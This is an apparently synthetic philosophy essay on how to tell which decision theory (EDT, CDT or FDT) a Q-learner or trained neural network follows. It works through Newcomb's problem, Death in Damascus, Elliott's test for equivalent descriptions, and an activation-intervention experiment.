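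On the realist view, the calculation inside a learner determines which decision theory it follows. This view can explain the learner's choices and predict what will happen if something inside the learner changes. Suppose that two learners make the same choice in every version of Newcomb's problem, so that no record of those choices would show which learner was which. One calculates its choices from a stored estimate of the predictor's accuracy, while the other looks them up in a table with an entry for each version. If a fault changes the first learner's estimate from 0.99 to 0.5, that learner will switch to taking both boxes in every version with the usual prizes. A fault in one entry of the table would change the second learner's choice in only that version.

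Realists have difficulty saying which differences between calculations matter. If every difference matters, a program that adds its terms in a different order follows a different theory. If only differences in the resulting choices matter, realism becomes the as-if view. Elliott, a realist about beliefs, does not require an agent to multiply probabilities by utilities and then add, because that is only one way for beliefs and utilities to determine preferences as expected utility theory describes.

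### When two descriptions say the same thing

Elliott compares beliefs to lengths. We normally measure lengths on a scale where joining two rods means adding their numbers, so rods of 2 and 3 meters make one of 5 meters. But we could also record each length as ten raised to its number of meters. The rods would then measure 100 and 1,000, and joining them would mean multiplying, which gives 100,000. The rods are the same, and any physical law about length would still hold if we rewrote it for the new scale.

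In the same way, two decision theories express the same thing if we can translate between them under two conditions:

- We translate each independent ingredient, such as beliefs or utilities, separately, using a fixed rule that looks only at the number we are translating.
- Every combination of beliefs and utilities leads to the same preferences before and after translation.

Zynda's scores pass this test because a fixed rule converts each probability into a score (multiply by nine and add one) and the utilities stay the same. On Elliott's account, the probabilities and the scores therefore describe the same beliefs.

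A third description of the learner with the tickets fails. Suppose it thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, but values a dollar at 0.8 if it rains and 1.2 if it stays dry. The rain ticket is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 40 and the dry ticket 0.5 × 1.2 × 70 = 42, as before. But the value of $100, which was 100 in any weather, is now 80 in rain and 120 in dry weather. No function of the dollar amount alone could give both values. This description therefore attributes a different psychology to the learner, although it predicts the same choices.

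Zynda's own response was more skeptical. As Meacham and Weisberg interpret him, the only real facts about a learner's beliefs are those shared by every description of the same preferences, such as that it thinks dry weather is more likely than rain. They object that we also need to know *how much* more likely. For example, in Newcomb's problem, a learner that follows EDT thinks the opaque box is more likely to be full if it takes only that box than if it takes both. This is true whether the predictor's accuracy is 0.5003 or 0.99, but EDT recommends taking one box only at 0.99. Elliott does count how much more likely the learner thinks one outcome is than another as a real fact about its beliefs, because this affects how it trades off beliefs against utilities.

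Elliott's test can be extended to EDT and CDT, which he does not discuss. Suppose a chooser stores one probability of a full box for each action, 0.99 for one-boxing and 0.01 for two-boxing, and uses these to calculate which action is worth more. The chooser follows EDT if we call these numbers conditional probabilities, but if we call them causal probabilities, it follows CDT and believes that its action influences the prediction. The numbers and choices are the same under either label, so the two descriptions pass the test.

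The labels matter once the chooser has a second set of numbers, such as the odds it would accept when a coin toss picks its action, because we can then ask which set determines its choice.

### What a Q-learner calculates

A Q-learner stores only Q-values, which Bell and colleagues define as predictions of future reward *conditional on* taking an action. That definition sounds like EDT, and the update rule uses no causal graph. But in Newcomb's problem, when the predictor knows only the learner's policy, a learner that converges takes both boxes, as CDT recommends.

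There is also a case for calling the rule causal. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) reports the philosopher James Woodward's suggestion that classical reinforcement learning might be a very narrow form of causal learning. It is narrow because it usually covers only the learner's own actions and the rewards that follow. It also aims at reward, whereas causal learning traditionally aims at an accurate picture of the world. Random exploration supports Woodward's suggestion, because each exploratory action is a randomized experiment if the predictor cannot foresee the random draws. The average rewards under a fixed policy then show what each action causes.

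But the learner uses the same rule when the predictor foresees the draws. Its averages then also include the evidence that the action gives about the prediction, so whether a Q-value measures an effect or only a correlation depends on the environment.

The rule also fails to separate beliefs from utilities, which all three theories treat as distinct. A Q-value of 8 could come from a reward of 8 every time, or from a reward of 10 four times in five and nothing otherwise. Suppose a Q-learner has learned values of 10 for one box and 5 for two, and someone raises the contents of the transparent box from 5 to 12. An agent with separate beliefs and utilities would switch to two boxes as soon as it learned of the change. The Q-learner has no separate record of rewards to update. With a learning rate of 0.5, it has to try two boxes twice, raising that Q-value to 8.5 and then to 10.25, before the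 value exceeds the 10 for one box.

A realist should therefore conclude that the Q-learner implements none of the three theories. This standard need not exclude people who act from habit without calculating, since a habit may preserve the result of an earlier calculation, which the Q-learner never did. The weaker claim that EDT fits the Q-learner's choices still holds once it has settled and its Q-values are accurate, if we suppose that it knows its own policy.

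The as-if view leads to much the same verdict if we consider theories besides EDT, CDT and FDT. Suppose a Q-learner in Death in Damascus has Q-values of 9 for Damascus and 5 for Aleppo, a learning rate of 0.1 and, for now, no exploration. Death waits in Damascus each time, so the reward is zero and the Q-value for Damascus shrinks by a tenth per round. After six rounds it is 4.8, and the learner leaves for Aleppo. The update rule predicts exactly when it switches. An EDT or CDT agent that knew it was about to stay in Damascus would prefer Aleppo from the start. FDT recommends choosing evenly at random, which would produce this sequence of seven choices with probability 1/128. We could make EDT or CDT fit by supposing that the learner's beliefs change a little each round, but we would have to read those beliefs off the Q-values. The update rule is the better theory of this learner on either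 view.

### Evidence from inside a trained network

Nobody writes down the rule a large neural network uses to make choices, so a realist has to look for it in the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it works on a problem. A realist can't rely on a language model's stated reasons instead, because they are also outputs and may not describe the calculation behind the choice.

An experimenter could first train a simple program to read a belief from the network's activations, such as the belief that its action causes the prediction. Success would show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, the experimenter could alter the activations that carry the belief and see whether the choice changes.

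Suppose a network facing Newcomb's problem represents three things: that forecasts match choices 99% of the time, that its action does not influence the forecast, and that the forecast depends on its decision rule. The experimenter changes one of these at a time and leaves the other two alone. The theories then predict different patterns:

| What the experimenter changes | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
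| Nothing | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| The action now strongly influences the forecast | One box | One box | One box |
| Forecasts now match choices only half the time | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |
| The forecast no longer depends on the decision rule | Two boxes | One box | Two boxes |

A network that had memorized an answer would give it in every row. The test could therefore distinguish between explanations that fit the same choices, including EDT and FDT in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where both recommend taking one box.

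The program with the news bonus shows why the second step is necessary. An experimenter who searched the program would find CDT's values and might wrongly conclude that it was a CDT agent. If the experimenter raised the program's probability of a full box from 0.5 to 0.8, CDT's value for each action would rise by $300,000 and each bonus would fall by the same amount, so the totals would not change. The causal belief is what Elliott calls a "spinning wheel", a part that turns without moving anything else.

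A negative result is harder to interpret. If the choice doesn't change, it might be that the network doesn't use the belief, or that it stores another copy that the experimenter missed. A positive result can also mislead, because the third row of the table gives the network conflicting beliefs. A forecast that depends on the network's rule should match its choices more than half the time. No ordinary problem would put the network in that state, so its response might not show how it usually chooses. The network might also use one calculation for puzzles about boxes and another for prisoner's dilemmas, so the experimenter would have to repeat the test on different kinds of problem.

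Even a complete account of the network's workings might not show whether it follows FDT, which intervenes on the decision rule, or updateless EDT, which conditions on it. If the network stores just one expected payoff for each rule and picks the rule with the highest, then by Elliott's test FDT and updateless EDT are two names for the same calculation.
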